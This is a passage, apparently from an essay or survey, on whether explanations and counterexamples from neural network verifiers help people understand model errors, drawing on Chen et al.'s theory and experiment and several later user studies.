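### What the reader has to know already

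Even a perfectly clear explanation may not help someone recognize a model's mistake. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) argue that whether it helps depends on what the reader already knows about the task. They write f(x) for the correct answer for an input x and g(x) for the model's answer, so the model makes an error when the two differ.

Most explanation methods use only the model. Chen and colleagues prove two results about such explanations for readers with no knowledge of the task:

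- If the reader can't see the model's answer, an explanation can help them predict it.
- If the reader can see the answer, an explanation can't tell them anything more about whether it is correct.

The second result holds because the explanation is computed from the input and the model, without using the correct answer. It therefore adds no information about f(x) beyond what the model contains. Chen and colleagues also assume that g(x) is the best answer the model can give. A reader who knows nothing about the task can then do no better than accept g(x).

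They illustrate this with an alien who doesn't understand human language. A model labels an article "sports", and the explanation highlights the word "basketball". The alien learns that the model connects this word with sports, but can't tell whether it should. A human reader can tell, because they know what basketball is.

A safety property adds information about the correct answer that doesn't come from the network. Someone who knows nothing about the toy network's purpose can still see that an output of 0.8 breaks a limit of 0.5. But even if they also learn that the violation occurs when x1 − x2 is above 0.5 and x2 + x3 is at most 1, they can't say whether the network gives too much weight to the difference or the limit is too strict unless they know what the inputs measure. The ACAS Xu experts could dismiss some valid counterexamples as unimportant only because they knew about aircraft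 encounters.

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment with 242 people, who guessed from someone's age and education whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw a simulated model's prediction and which of the two features had supposedly mattered more. For 106 of them, the features were called only "A" and "B", so they couldn't use what they knew about income. This group agreed with the model 71 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the others.

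Another comparison involved 70 participants who believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. When a prediction matched their expectations and the explanation highlighted education, they agreed with the prediction 91 percent of the time. When the explanation for the same kind of prediction highlighted age, implying that being young led to a high income, agreement fell to 84 percent. The explanation therefore had a small effect.

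Chen and colleagues say the experiment supports their argument but does not directly validate the theorems. It measured whether people agreed with invented predictions, not whether they could find real errors. But the group with unnamed features was in much the same position as an engineer reading a rule about "neuron 17", and that group was more willing to accept whatever the model predicted.

### The missing studies of neural network explanations

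There seems to be no published study in which people read counterexamples from a neural network verifier or explanations that a solver has proved correct. However, *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) warns that explanations based on sufficient subsets may be too large for human decision makers.

The closest study is probably *Beyond Attribution* (2024), which tested explanations of an image classifier. Some participants saw conditions that were supposed to be sufficient for the prediction, and others saw how much each part of the image had contributed. The sufficient conditions improved the precision of people's predictions about the model by 8.1 percent. Explanations that showed which changes would alter the prediction improved it by 14.2 percent. This suggests that both kinds can be useful, but the sufficient conditions came from a version of Anchors, so they were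 not proven to be sufficient.

*FaCT* (2025) asked people about a network's internal concepts, which are closer to the neurons in a formal rule. Its survey, which received 38 complete responses, showed people the ten images that most strongly activated each concept and asked whether the concept was interpretable. A person might recognize "wheels" in the ten images, but that wouldn't show whether the concept helps them understand a violation. *VisionLogic* tested understanding more directly by having people predict a network's answers, and its mixed results for huskies and foxes show that an interpretable concept doesn't always help.

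A direct test would be fairly simple to design. For a single violation, researchers could randomly assign engineers to see the counterexample alone, a sufficient subset or a formula for the failing region. The engineers would then predict which new inputs also fail and propose a correction. Random assignment would avoid the main weakness of the Bosch experiment, and the predictions would measure understanding more reliably than ratings do.

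### Names and requirements inside a network

The Bosch results apply best to a network's inputs and outputs. An engineer can name the distance to an intruder or the advisory "strong left", and the property specifies which outputs are allowed. This is harder with image classifiers, because a pixel has a position but no meaning of its own, so even a proved subset of pixels needs interpretation.

The comparison fails inside a network because nobody writes requirements for hidden neurons. The Bosch tool can report that a channel is passive when it should be master only because engineers wrote a requirement for that channel. In the toy network, h1 is 0.8 and h2 is 0 on the counterexample, and the property requires only that their difference be at most 0.5. Either lowering h1 to 0.5 or raising h2 to 0.3 would satisfy it, so the property doesn't determine which neuron is at fault.

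The correction is different too. A Bosch engineer can rewrite the faulty requirement or change the component it belongs to, then rerun the check. Retraining a network usually changes many weights at once, so an engineer who has correctly diagnosed one neuron may still not know what to do.
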